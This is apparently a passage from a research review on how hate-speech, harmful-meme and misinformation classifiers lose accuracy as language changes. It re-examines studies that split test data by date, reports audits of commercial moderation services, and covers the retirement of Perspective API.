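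Small changes in macro-F1 can also hide large changes in behaviour. On the Spanish tweets, the classifier's recall for hate fell from 55% to 42% with the chronological split, while its precision rose from 66% to 84%. It flagged tweets much less readily. On the Chinese posts, recall rose from 64% to 75% and precision fell from 75% to 66%. An operator would notice either change in recall and precision, although macro-F1 moved by less than a point.

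The difficulty of the test set also matters. Jin and colleagues tested OpenAssistant, a general language model that had learned from neither training set, on both English test sets from the cooking-show collection. It scored 64.3 on the random test set and 71.5 on the newer one. The newer tweets contained more swearing, which may have made them easier for this model to classify. The trained classifiers lost 17 points on the newer tweets even though OpenAssistant did better on them, so the 17 points may understate how much old training data hurts performance.

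Their chronological split also did not guarantee that every test post was newer than every training post, because they sorted abusive and harmless posts separately and took the newest 15% of each for testing. If most of the abuse came from one period, the abusive and harmless test posts have different dates, and some harmless training posts may be newer than some abusive test posts.

### The cooking show again

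Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, asked whether hate speech detection degrades more over time than other tasks do. They trained ten text encoders on five kinds of Twitter data and compared each with a version trained on an equally large set that included tweets from the test period.

| Task | Average points lost without recent training data |
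|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4.5 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 2.4 |
| Deciding whether a name refers to a given thing | 1.7 |
| Classifying the topic | 0.8 |
| Classifying the sentiment as positive or negative | −0.1 |

Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the order to names and events. For example, "I think I'm in love" is positive in any year, but an insult to a television contestant makes sense only to people who know the programme.

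Part of the loss on hate speech arose because the older training tweets contained a smaller share of hate than the control's. When the team gave the control the same share as the older set, its average advantage fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and for two of the ten encoders it turned slightly negative. However, the team discarded some training tweets to equalise the shares, so the control may have done worse partly because it had fewer tweets to learn from.

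This study and the one by Jin and colleagues are not independent evidence, because their hate speech data come from the same collection of tweets. The test tweets here date from 4 to 14 March 2015, and the training tweets end the day before. Slow changes in the language can hardly explain a loss of several points within eleven days. Fifteen test tweets were misclassified in all 30 runs without recent training data and classified correctly in all 30 runs with it. The paper prints two of these tweets, both about the cooking show.

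All ten encoders were also pretrained on general text from the test period before being trained to detect hate, but they still lost accuracy. Pretraining on unlabelled tweets about a programme was evidently not enough for them to predict which remarks these annotators would label hateful.

### Ten years of Persian tweets

The Persian collection that Bokaei, Magdy and Webber built for their study of implicit hate has 1,000 tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. Bokaei and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 trained on other Persian tweets, from 2020 to early 2023. It did well on recent years and badly on early ones, which they interpret as a possible sign of distribution shift. But two models without that gap in their training data show nearly the same pattern:

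| F1 out of 100 | Llama 3, trained on 2020–23 | Llama 3, trained on all ten years | GPT-5, no training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| 2015 | 65.2 | 77.3 | 50.6 |
| 2017 | 69.2 | 80.6 | 57.7 |
| 2019 | 85.3 | 88.4 | 75.7 |
| 2021 | 90.9 | 86.6 | 69.7 |
| 2022 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 90.6 |

The early tweets were harder to classify, and a smaller share of them were hateful. Bokaei and colleagues report yearly figures of 5.9% at first and 15.6% at the peak. These can only be each year's share of all the hateful tweets, since 31% of the collection is hateful. On that reading, about 18% of the tweets were hateful in the first year and 48% in the peak year. A higher share of hateful tweets raises F1, but it can't fully explain the higher F1 on later tweets, because GPT-5's recall also rose, from 66% in 2013 to 88% in 2022.

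Subtracting one Llama model's scores from the other's removes most of this common pattern. On tweets from 2013 to 2017, the model trained on recent tweets scored 8 points lower on average than the one trained on all years. On tweets from 2018 to 2022, the difference was less than one point. A gap of at least three years between training and test data therefore seems to have lowered scores by about 8 points, not the 30 one might infer from the first column. Each year's test set has only 200 tweets, so the figure for any single year is rough.

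This model was trained on newer tweets and did worse on older ones. Justen and colleagues found little or no loss in that direction. The difference may be because the Persian tweets are several years apart and the German comments only months apart.

### Hatevolution and its falling scores

General language models need no labelled examples of hate speech, so outdated examples can't worsen their performance. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether their performance still varies with the date of the posts. The study ran 20 models, including general language models, trained hate classifiers and two commercial moderation services, on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singapore dataset.

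For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell over the six years and F1 on harmless posts rose. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older meanings of words. They give the example of "gammon", which used to mean only ham and became a political insult in Britain.

A shrinking share of hateful posts would also lower the scores for hateful posts and raise the scores for harmless ones. The paper does not give the yearly shares, but they can be calculated from the results for FLAN-T5-small, a small language model that correctly identified no hateful posts in any year. If it called every post harmless, its F1 on harmless posts equals 2q/(1 + q), where q is the share of harmless posts. Its F1 was 0.671 in 2017, which gives q = 0.505, and 0.828 in 2022, which gives q = 0.706. The share of hateful posts therefore fell from about half to about 29%. Other models that missed all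 the hateful posts in one of those years give almost the same shares.

Once the shares are known, the two published F1 scores determine how often a model caught hate and how often it flagged harmless posts. If h and n are the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, the share of all posts that the model got wrong is

e = 1 / (1 + h/(2(1 − h)) + n/(2(1 − n))),

and the share that it correctly flagged is e·h/(2(1 − h)). For GPT-4o in 2022, e is 0.313 and the correctly flagged share is 0.238. Dividing by the hateful share of 0.294 gives a recall of 0.81. The same steps give these approximate figures:

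| Model | F1 for hate, 2017 → 2022 | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 81% → 81% | 31% → 36% |
| Perspective API | 0.49 → 0.44 | 35% → 34% | 8% → 8% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 49% → 49% | 44% → 44% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 → 0.56 | 74% → 66% | 23% → 30% |

mT0-large behaved the same in 2017 and 2022, and was scarcely better than guessing in either year, although the paper singles it out as an example of long-term decline. GPT-4o caught as much hate in 2022 as in 2017 and raised slightly more false alarms. Its F1 fell by 16 points, but the new mix of posts alone would have lowered it from 0.76 to about 0.64 if the model had behaved exactly as in 2017, so other causes explain only about 3 points of the fall.

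FLAN-T5-xl seems to have got worse at both tasks. But the published 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts, about 60 of them hateful, and recall measured on 60 posts has a margin of error of about 11 points. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that these models did worse on newer posts. It also doesn't show that they handled new insults as well as old ones, because few of the posts may have contained new insults.

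### Do older benchmarks rank models wrongly?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues mainly conclude that good scores on undated benchmarks do not carry over to dated posts. They ranked the 20 models on four established hate speech benchmarks and on the Reddit posts, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They report correlations between −0.28 and −0.15. The 90% confidence intervals all include zero, so even at face value these figures would not establish that the rankings tend to be opposed.

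The paper's own scores give quite different correlations, however:

| Undated benchmark | Correlation with Reddit ranking, as reported | Recalculated from the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 |

The recalculation uses the average F1 over the six years, the measure the paper describes. The scores and the reported correlations can't both be right, and the individual rankings are consistent with the higher figures. FLAN-T5-small, for example, comes last on HateCheck and second to last on the Reddit posts. These models' rankings on the undated benchmarks predicted their rankings on dated posts fairly well.

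The one real exception involves four versions of the encoder RoBERTa, which researchers had trained on successive rounds of sentences written to fool hate classifiers. The last version has the highest HateCheck score, a macro-F1 of 0.95, but scores only 0.59 on the Reddit posts. The first version scores 0.62 on HateCheck and 0.60 on Reddit. The later rounds greatly improved the HateCheck score without improving the Reddit score, which suggests that the training fit one style of test too closely. That problem may have nothing to do with change over time.

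### Replacing a familiar word with a new one

A second experiment in *Hatevolution* isolates the effect of new vocabulary better than sorting text by date does. It uses 341 sentences from Reddit, each paired with a copy in which a newly coined word or phrase replaces a familiar one of similar meaning. The new terms entered English between 2020 and 2023 and include "doomscrolling" and "long covid". Because the meaning stays roughly the same, a classifier should give both versions the same label.

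Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o did so on 9.4% and Perspective API on 2.9%. A few models never changed a label, but only because they gave every sentence the same one.

Swapping any word may change some verdicts, so the experiment needs a comparison in which an ordinary synonym replaces the familiar word. Without it, the 9.4% might reflect GPT-4o's general instability. The sentences are also a weak test of missed hate, because only about 6% of them, or roughly 20, are hateful by the same calculation as before. A new word like "doomscrolling" isn't used to attack a group.

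### Words that gain a hostile sense

Old words that gain a hostile meaning are harder for a classifier. "Snowflake" still refers to snow, but it is now also a political insult. A classifier trained on older text may miss the insult, and one that learns to flag the word will also flag weather reports.

In November 2026, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, released a lexicon of such words. It has 19 entries, among them "snowflake", "ratchet", "karen" and "curry", with 117 senses in all, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. The team started from 21,263 entries in existing lists of offensive words and narrowed them down in steps:

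1. They kept words with both a neutral and a derogatory sense in Wiktionary that also occurred in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. This left 2,503.
2. A small language model read the definitions without seeing the word itself and judged whether they included both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. This left 522.
3. Two larger models judged each word twice, once in the role of a linguist from the early twentieth century and once as a modern one. A word passed if the two roles disagreed about whether it was offensive. This left 23.
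4. People read the definitions and examples of use, and removed four more.

The third step was very unstable. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their selections on average, and runs of the two different models about 5%. Franzese and colleagues therefore pooled ten runs for each model and kept the words that appeared in both pools. All five words they had picked in advance as clear examples survived, but this doesn't show how many other suitable words the procedure lost.

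The lexicon also can't be used to date the changes in meaning. Its two sets of texts leave a gap between 1964 and 2001, and newspapers avoided printing insults, as the paper acknowledges. The lexicon includes "swine" and "wench", though people used both as insults long before 1964. Every word in it moved from neutral to hostile, so it can't be used to test classifiers on reclaimed slurs.

Franzese and colleagues introduce their lexicon by stating that hate speech detection degrades over time. They cite earlier studies for this and did not test a classifier themselves. One of those studies, an Italian study from 2020, found that two classifiers lost 0.23 and 0.28 F1 points on tweets from a six-month period, according to Justen and colleagues. The lexicon could help researchers test whether changed meanings cause such losses. A researcher could collect equal numbers of posts that use "snowflake"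 as an insult and as a weather term, then compare classifiers trained before and after the insult spread. If the later classifier caught more of the insults without flagging more of the weather posts, the new sense would be the likely reason.

### When the training data already contain the future

Time splits are easy to define for a classifier that learns only from dated, labelled posts. A language model, however, first learns from general text up to its training cutoff. If someone then trains it on tweets from 2019 and tests it on tweets from 2021, the labelled training data are older than the test data, but the general text may run to 2023. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) therefore treats the dates of the general text and the labelled examples as separate variables, and scores models for different combinations of these dates and the test year.

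General training text written after the test posts can help a model in two ways. It may include the test posts, perhaps with their labels, since many hate speech collections are public. It may also include articles explaining what a new insult means. Learning from those articles is legitimate, but no classifier could have done so when the insult first appeared, so a test on old posts overstates how well the model would do on next month's posts.

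This limits what can be concluded from the steady results in *Hatevolution*. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023 and the newest Reddit posts date from 2022, so its stable recall is evidence only about posts from before its cutoff. Di Bonaventura and colleagues checked whether verdicts on the new words changed more often for later years, and found no such pattern. But for 2023, every model's rate of changed verdicts is either 0 or 12.5%, which suggests that the check for that year used just eight sentence pairs.

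In other fields, tests on events after the cutoff give mixed results. All four models in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) did worse at forecasting whether cancer trials would be completed, while *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found no significant change for drug targets. An equivalent test for hate speech would use posts written after every model's cutoff, with the same share of hate as an older comparison set. It would also have to block web search, which the models could use to look up new slang.

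Testing a classifier on text newer than its training data requires knowing when that data ends. Di Bonaventura and colleagues could find no such date for either of the two moderation services they tested, Perspective API and OpenAI's, so anyone testing these services this way can't be sure where to split older text from newer.

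## Tests split by date on memes and image posts

A meme's picture can be much older than its caption. Many memes use a template, a picture that people keep reusing with new words or details. For example, in "Is This a Pigeon?", a man misidentifies a butterfly, and users relabel the man and the butterfly to mock similar mistakes. According to *A Template Is All You Meme* (Bates, Christensen and colleagues, 2023), this template became popular in 2011 and again in April 2018, and by June 2018 there was a version with a woman, which some users took to be about gender transition. A classifier trained in 2017 could have learned to recognize the picture without any training examples that had that meaning.

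The meanings of symbols also change. People first used Pepe the Frog much like an emoticon, but it later became a symbol of the alt-right, a far-right movement. A sad version of the frog is a separate template that just expresses disappointment, so recognising the frog is not enough to label the meme.

Image encoders have trouble with pictures newer than their training data. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data end in 2020, was about 8% less accurate than more recently trained models at matching pictures with text from 2021 and 2022. Many meme classifiers are built on CLIP, so they may have the same weakness, though the newer models differed from CLIP in more than the dates of their training data.

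Bates and colleagues ran a test that resembles a time split, rearranging existing meme collections so that each template appeared only in the training data or only in the test data. Scores should have fallen if classifiers relied on remembering templates. With the largest encoder, F1 fell from 63.6 to 59.3 out of 100 on MultiOFF, a collection about the 2016 US election, but it rose on four of the six tasks, including from 71.8 to 86.3 on detecting misogyny. Unfamiliar templates can hardly explain a gain that large. The rearrangement also changed which memes were in the test data, and the new ones were probably easier for other reasons, so the experiment provides little evidence about how classifiers age.

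### Fakeddit, 2008 to 2019

In *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, Stepanova and Ross (2023) ran an early test split by date on posts with pictures. They used about 650,000 posts from Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts labelled as true or as some kind of fake. Their classifier combined the outputs of a text encoder and an image encoder (middle fusion). The text was the post's title, so the study did not test words inside images.

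Macro-F1 for telling true posts from fake ones was 0.85 with a random split and 0.78 with a time split of the same size. For sorting posts into six classes, it was 0.60 with the random split and 0.52 with the time split. True posts made up about a third of the older training data but 69% of the newest posts, so part of the drop could be due to label shift. Recall for each class doesn't depend on the class shares in the test data. It fell by 13 points for fake posts and rose by 4 for true ones, an average loss of 4.5 points.

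In a second experiment, they trained on posts up to May 2017 and tested on five later windows of about five months each. They also resampled the windows so that all five had the same proportion of each class, and scored them again.

| Test window | Fake posts | Accuracy | Accuracy with equal class shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 – April 2018 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| May – September 2018 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
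| September 2018 – February 2019 | 41% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| February – July 2019 | 37% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| July – November 2019 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Accuracy fell by 42 points overall but by only 18 with equal class shares, so the changing mix of posts accounts for more than half of the fall. The mix also explains much of the high early accuracy, because labelling every post fake would have scored 0.76 in the first window.

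Stepanova and Ross conclude that such a classifier would need retraining about once a year, but one sudden drop is weak evidence for that. In the last three windows the classifier did worse than chance, so features it had learned to associate with fake posts must have become more common in true ones. The labelling method could explain this. Every post got its label from the forum it appeared in, so all posts from r/theonion count as satire and all posts from r/mildlyinteresting count as true. If the classifier learned to recognise forums, a change in which forums dominate the data would look like ageing. Stepanova and Ross say it is unclear whether the changes in the forums' shares reflect Reddit itself or how the posts were collected.

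The six-class model identified 87.2% of manipulated pictures with the random split and 86.5% with the time split, which fits the idea that some visual evidence stays useful over time. Stepanova and Ross suggest that photo editing leaves similar traces whatever the subject. But all the manipulated pictures came from a single forum, so the model may have learned that forum's style.

### RepMD and the memes of 2025

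Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the main dated test on memes in *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*. They found no usable dated benchmark, so they collected 2,000 memes from Twitter, 500 for each quarter of 2025. Three experienced annotators labelled the memes and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). In each quarter, 400 memes served as history and 100 as the test set.

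Their method, RepMD, assumes that new harmful memes reuse old ways of constructing an attack. For example, some Minecraft players use the game's exploding "Creeper" in place of a real weapon to express violence. RepMD stores such patterns in a "design concept graph", borrowing the idea from attack trees, which security engineers draw to show the steps of a possible break-in. It works as follows:

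1. Five vision-language models judge each historical meme. If at least three get it wrong, RepMD keeps it as a failure.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, explains each failure and sorts the meme under a heading such as gender, religion or politics. It also condenses the explanations into general advice, which RepMD adds to the detection prompt.
3. The same model reconstructs how somebody might have designed the meme. For each element it asks what could have replaced it, why the designer chose it, and whether the replacement would still be harmful. The answers become steps in the graph, joined by "and", "or" and "not" and leading to a goal, such as pinning a general fault on one group.
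4. RepMD prunes steps that repeat one another. It scores a pair of steps i and j as max(0, sim(i, root) − sim(i, j)), where sim measures shared wording and the root is the goal that the steps serve. A step scores well if it resembles its goal but not the other steps. A matrix method (singular value decomposition) then picks out the weakest nodes, and about three quarters stay.
5. For a new meme, RepMD retrieves related steps from the graph. The model under test turns them into guidance and then gives its verdict.

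RepMD's model weights never change, so updating it means rebuilding its graph. Jiang and colleagues compared a graph from the previous quarter with one from the same quarter as the test memes. They made the same comparison with the training data for RA-HMD, an existing system that fine-tunes a vision-language model on hateful memes and looks up similar examples.

| Accuracy (%) | April–June | July–September | October–December |
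|---|---|---|---|
| RA-HMD, same quarter | 44.9 | 51.5 | 55.2 |
| RA-HMD, previous quarter | 31.2 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o, no graph | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| GPT-4o, same quarter | 60 | 66 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, previous quarter | 65 | 65 | 78 |
| Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, no graph | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, same quarter | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, previous quarter | 80 | 80 | 85 |

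RA-HMD lost between 11 and 14 points with the older data. GPT-4o with the graph gained 5 points in one comparison and lost 1 and 2 in the others, and Doubao, a model from ByteDance, didn't change. Taken at face value, these results mean that fine-tuning on three-month-old memes lowers scores a lot, while a graph of the same age works as well as a fresh one.

### Problems with the quarterly scores

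With 100 test memes per quarter, an accuracy of 65% has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 9 points. The comparison between graphs is somewhat more precise because GPT-4o judged the same memes with both. Over the three quarters, GPT-4o got two more memes right out of 300 with the older graph. If a fifth of its verdicts differed between the two graphs, the margin on that change would be about 5 points. In that case, a loss as large as RA-HMD's is unlikely, but a loss of 4 points would still fit the data.

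RA-HMD's loss of 11 to 14 points is too large and consistent to be chance, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to the age of the training data. In one quarter, RA-HMD scored 44.9% even when trained on data from that quarter, and 31.2% when trained on older data. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, and outdated training data alone should push accuracy towards that level, not far below it. Something else seems to have gone wrong, perhaps in the training or in how the team read the system's answers.

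Other figures are odd too:

- An accuracy of 44.9% is impossible on 100 memes unless it averages several runs.
- On 100 memes, about one score in five should be a multiple of five. Of the 18 scores for GPT-4o and Doubao, 16 are. A test set of 20 memes would produce such scores, but not the other two (66% and 78%).
- Jiang and colleagues call the changes between quarters "not significant" because their p-values, from 0.016 to 0.032, miss a threshold of 0.01. All of them would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. For Doubao the p-value is 0.020 although its accuracy was identical in every quarter, so the test must have compared something other than accuracy.

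The quarters also differ in difficulty, at least for GPT-4o, which improved from 50% to 65% without any graph. Doubao stayed at 65% throughout. Ageing would have lowered GPT-4o's score, since the later memes are further from its training data. As in the text studies, only comparisons within a column are reliable.

Even with perfect scores, the test would be narrow. RepMD got a new graph every quarter, so the test measures only how much performance drops when the graph is one quarter behind. The existing data could also have been used to run the early 2025 graph on memes from October to December, which would have shown how performance changes when the graph isn't updated. The detection prompt also supplies the meme's text as characters, so the test leaves out errors in reading text from the image.

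Jiang and colleagues explain the stable results by continuity within online groups, whose members copy the style of their opinion leaders. That is believable for Minecraft players or K-pop fans over three months, but it gives less reason to expect stable results for a new group or one that changes its style to avoid detection. Jiang and colleagues attribute only 5% of the errors they inspected to memes with a completely new design concept, but a three-month gap leaves little time for new concepts to appear.

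### From one type of meme to another

The paper has better evidence on differences between types of meme than on changes over time. Jiang and colleagues took racist, misogynistic, offensive, sarcastic and toxic memes from an existing benchmark, GOAT-Bench. They built the graph either from memes of the type being tested or only from the other four types. Each type had between 743 and 2,080 test memes, so chance matters much less here.

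GPT-4o's average accuracy was 69.4% without a graph, 82.3% with a graph from the same type and 80.0% with one from the other types. RA-HMD, an existing detector, fell from 72.2% to 51.8%, and two others ended up below 50%. Most of the graph's benefit carried over to unfamiliar types, while the existing detectors lost nearly all the benefit of their training.

Accuracy fell most on sarcastic memes when the graph came from other types of meme. The average drop across the four models that used the graph was 3.0 points, compared with 1.4 points for racist memes. The loss is small, but it suggests that examples of open hostility only partly prepare a model for irony. The experiment didn't take dates into account, so it doesn't show how accuracy on either type changes over time.

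### Little else with dates

Very few other studies from 2025 or 2026 test harmful meme detection by date. Two detectors published in September 2026, *MemeTAG* and *Learn Before You Judge*, still report scores on established collections such as Hateful Memes and PrideMM. Even *Evolver* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which argues that evolving memes make trained detectors obsolete, tests its method on standard datasets.

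Three newer datasets come closer:

- Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MemeTrace*, collected 100 memes, some classic and some tied to events such as the 2024 US election. They compared GPT-4o alone with an agent that looks memes up online. Raters scored the accuracy of the safety assessments at 4.40 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 4.67 for the agent. The main results pool old and new memes, so they can't show whether GPT-4o did worse on the new ones.
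- *XFacta* (2025) contains only misinformation posts from after January 2024, later than GPT-4o's training cutoff. Measuring a loss would also require a comparable set of older posts.
- Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AVMeme Exam*, asked models about 1,032 sound and video memes and recorded the original year of each, which would allow a comparison of old and new ones. But the questions test understanding, not harm, and the older memes that people still remember tend to be the famous ones, which have had more written about them.

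### A test of pictured text, sarcasm and date together

No study described so far varies all three difficulties at once, so none shows whether they simply add up or make one another worse. For instance, a new kind of irony about last week's news might be far harder to classify than either an older kind of irony or plain hostility about the same news.

A test split by date needs sarcastic and literal memes, both hateful and harmless, from an older and a newer period, which makes eight groups. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a collection of 5,000 Arabic memes, uses "sarcasm" only as a subtype of harmless memes, so it can't measure how often a model misses sarcastic hate. Each classifier should judge every meme twice, once from the image alone and once with a correct transcript added. If the transcript removes the errors, the classifier had trouble reading the lettering. The memes should keep their original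 lettering, unlike the rebuilt ones in Hateful Memes.

To isolate age, the test would need an equal-sized control trained partly on newer memes, as in the text studies. Let D be the share of hateful memes flagged minus the share of harmless memes flagged. On the newer test memes, the cost of old training data is

L = D(recent training) − D(old training).

Calculating L separately for sarcastic and literal memes shows whether performance declines faster on sarcastic ones. For a general model that nobody retrains, the newer memes must postdate its training cutoff, and web search must be off. A later model could serve as the control if its lead over the first model on the older memes is subtracted from its lead on the newer ones.

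Splitting memes by date does not by itself keep training and test data separate, because people repost memes for years. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* reports that many duplicates appear in both the training and test data of Harm-P, a collection about US politics, and have distorted evaluations. Researchers would have to remove near-copies and note which templates are old, so that they could separate new captions on familiar pictures from new pictures. Annotators would also need each post's date and context, because otherwise they may read a symbol's current meaning into a meme made before the symbol's meaning changed.

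The test would have to be much larger than RepMD's. Researchers would need about 350 hateful memes in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 70% to 60% between them. With as many harmless memes, the eight groups need 2,800 in total. Testing whether recall falls 10 points more on sarcastic memes than on literal ones takes roughly twice that. Researchers would have to search for recent, sarcastic and hateful memes, so they could compare error rates between groups but not estimate how often a platform makes each error.

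## Audits and records of deployed systems

Anyone can test a moderation service that sells scores to the public, and audits of these services measure error rates on research datasets. Outsiders can't run experiments on the filters inside Facebook or Instagram, and the platforms' own records cover real posts but contain few error rates.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five services that score text for other companies. They sent the services about five million queries between March and August 2024, using four labelled collections. Civil Comments (long comments) and HateXplain (short posts) contain mostly explicit hate. SBIC (real posts that express stereotypes) and ToxiGen (partly machine-written text) contain mostly implicit hate.

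Each cell gives the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google Natural Language | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 54 |
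| Azure Content Moderator | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| Perspective API | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33%, but this report uses about 54% because half of the ToxiGen texts are hateful and the reported accuracy of 70.3% requires the higher rate.

The services other than Google's missed 8% to 28% of the hate in the two explicit collections and 25% to 75% in the two implicit ones. The collections also differ in length and style, so implicitness may not explain the whole gap. Google's service missed less implicit hate than most, but mainly because it flagged so much content overall.

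On ToxiGen, Google's service and Perspective API made opposite errors, as different models did on Turkish sarcasm. Google flagged 64% of the hateful texts and 39% of the harmless ones, while Perspective flagged 25% and 1%. Perspective was better at telling hateful text from harmless text, with an AUROC of 83 out of 100 against Google's 65, even though the difference between the two rates was about 24 points for both services. Perspective usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but most hateful texts still scored below its threshold. A customer could have caught much more implicit hate by lowering that threshold, while no threshold would have made Google's service as good.

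Perspective's AUROC of 97 on Civil Comments is less impressive than it looks because Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, also produced the labels. The score therefore partly measures agreement with Jigsaw's own idea of toxicity.

### Errors by group

The results for some groups are extreme. Google's service flagged 385 of the test's 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless.

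Most differences between groups are harder to interpret. The audit compares groups using a version of AUROC, calculated on a sample in which half the texts concern the group and half come from the whole collection. For texts about LGBTQIA+ people, OpenAI's service scored 72 on Civil Comments, its lowest result for any group there, and 95 on HateXplain, its highest. The service was the same in both tests, so the score must depend heavily on the particular texts.

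A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the name of the group. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain, then compared the scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the majority version, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05. An increase of 0.24 would move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, across a threshold of 0.5. Words for Latin Americans, however, often lowered the score. The swaps changed scores from OpenAI's service the least overall.

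The likely cause is a shortcut of the kind Hateful Memes was built to expose. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with these neutral group words are labeled as hate, and the services were probably trained on similar data.

To find which words drove the mistakes, the audit team hid different combinations of words in each misclassified text, queried the service again and calculated each word's average contribution to the score (its Shapley value). Words such as "gay", "jews" and "hindu" pushed harmless texts over the threshold, and "lucky", "health" and "brave" pulled hateful ones below it. The second pattern resembles the skunk meme, where a compliment hides the insult. But the team analysed only mistakes, so the results can't show how often the same words led to correct verdicts, and the swaps are better evidence that the services depend on identity words.

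Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the mistakes. They classed 19% to 28% of each service's misses as implicit hate. They also disagreed with the original label in 7% to 12% of the misses and 2% to 13% of the false alarms, and were unsure about many more. The error rates in the table are therefore somewhat too high, but not by enough to change the overall findings.

The audit covers only text, so it gives no direct evidence about memes. It also describes the services as they were in 2024. OpenAI's current moderation model, which accepts images, has a version date of September 2024, a month after the audit ended.

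### When the measuring tool changes

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the audit, surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of the 223 that were not critiques of the tool, 83 tested it as a classifier, and the other 140 used its scores to study online debate, filter training data for language models or grade what those models write.

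Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model over the years, since slurs and coded language change, but it gave users no way to stay on an old version and no full record of the updates. A 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, cited in the survey, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed set of sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic replies from language models. Although the text was unchanged, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark.

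Now suppose that a researcher measures toxicity on a forum with such a tool. In 2022 the tool flags 10% of the posts, and in 2025 it flags 6%. Call the two sets of posts A and B, call the two versions of the model v₁ and v₂, and let R be the share of posts flagged. The change is then

R(B, v₂) − R(A, v₁) = [R(B, v₂) − R(A, v₂)] + [R(A, v₂) − R(A, v₁)].

The first bracket is the change in the posts, as scored by the new version. The second is the change in the classifier, measured on the old posts. The researcher knows only the total, −4 points, and not R(A, v₂), the share of old posts that the new version flags. If that share is 10%, the posts account for the whole drop, and if it is 6%, the classifier does. If it is 5%, the forum became slightly more toxic while the published series showed an improvement.

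Rescoring the old posts would give the missing number if the researcher kept them and the service still runs. An easier precaution is to score the same few thousand posts every month and watch for jumps in the scores, although this only detects changes that affect similar posts. In a similar check, the audit repeated its first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results.

Keeping one version of a classifier fixed would stop updates from changing its scores, but changes in language would still affect them. If users replace a slur with a new code word, the classifier will detect less hate, and we can't tell from its scores alone whether people became kinder or just changed their vocabulary. Checking that requires people to label a sample from each period.

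Researchers will soon be unable to rescore text with Perspective. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will stay active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't directly support migration to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare a successor with Perspective. But researchers can't use the archive to score a forum post that isn't in it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also ask Jigsaw to release its model versions, which would let researchers fill in the missing term for older studies too.

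The same paper warns that OpenAI's moderation service has a similar weakness, because developers can call it by a name that always points to the latest model. OpenAI also gives its models dated names, and researchers should record the date. Downloadable guard models are easier to keep fixed, but their verdicts also depend on the written policy in the prompt, which few researchers document as carefully.

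### Meta's new enforcement systems

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies that supply human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which cites Axios.

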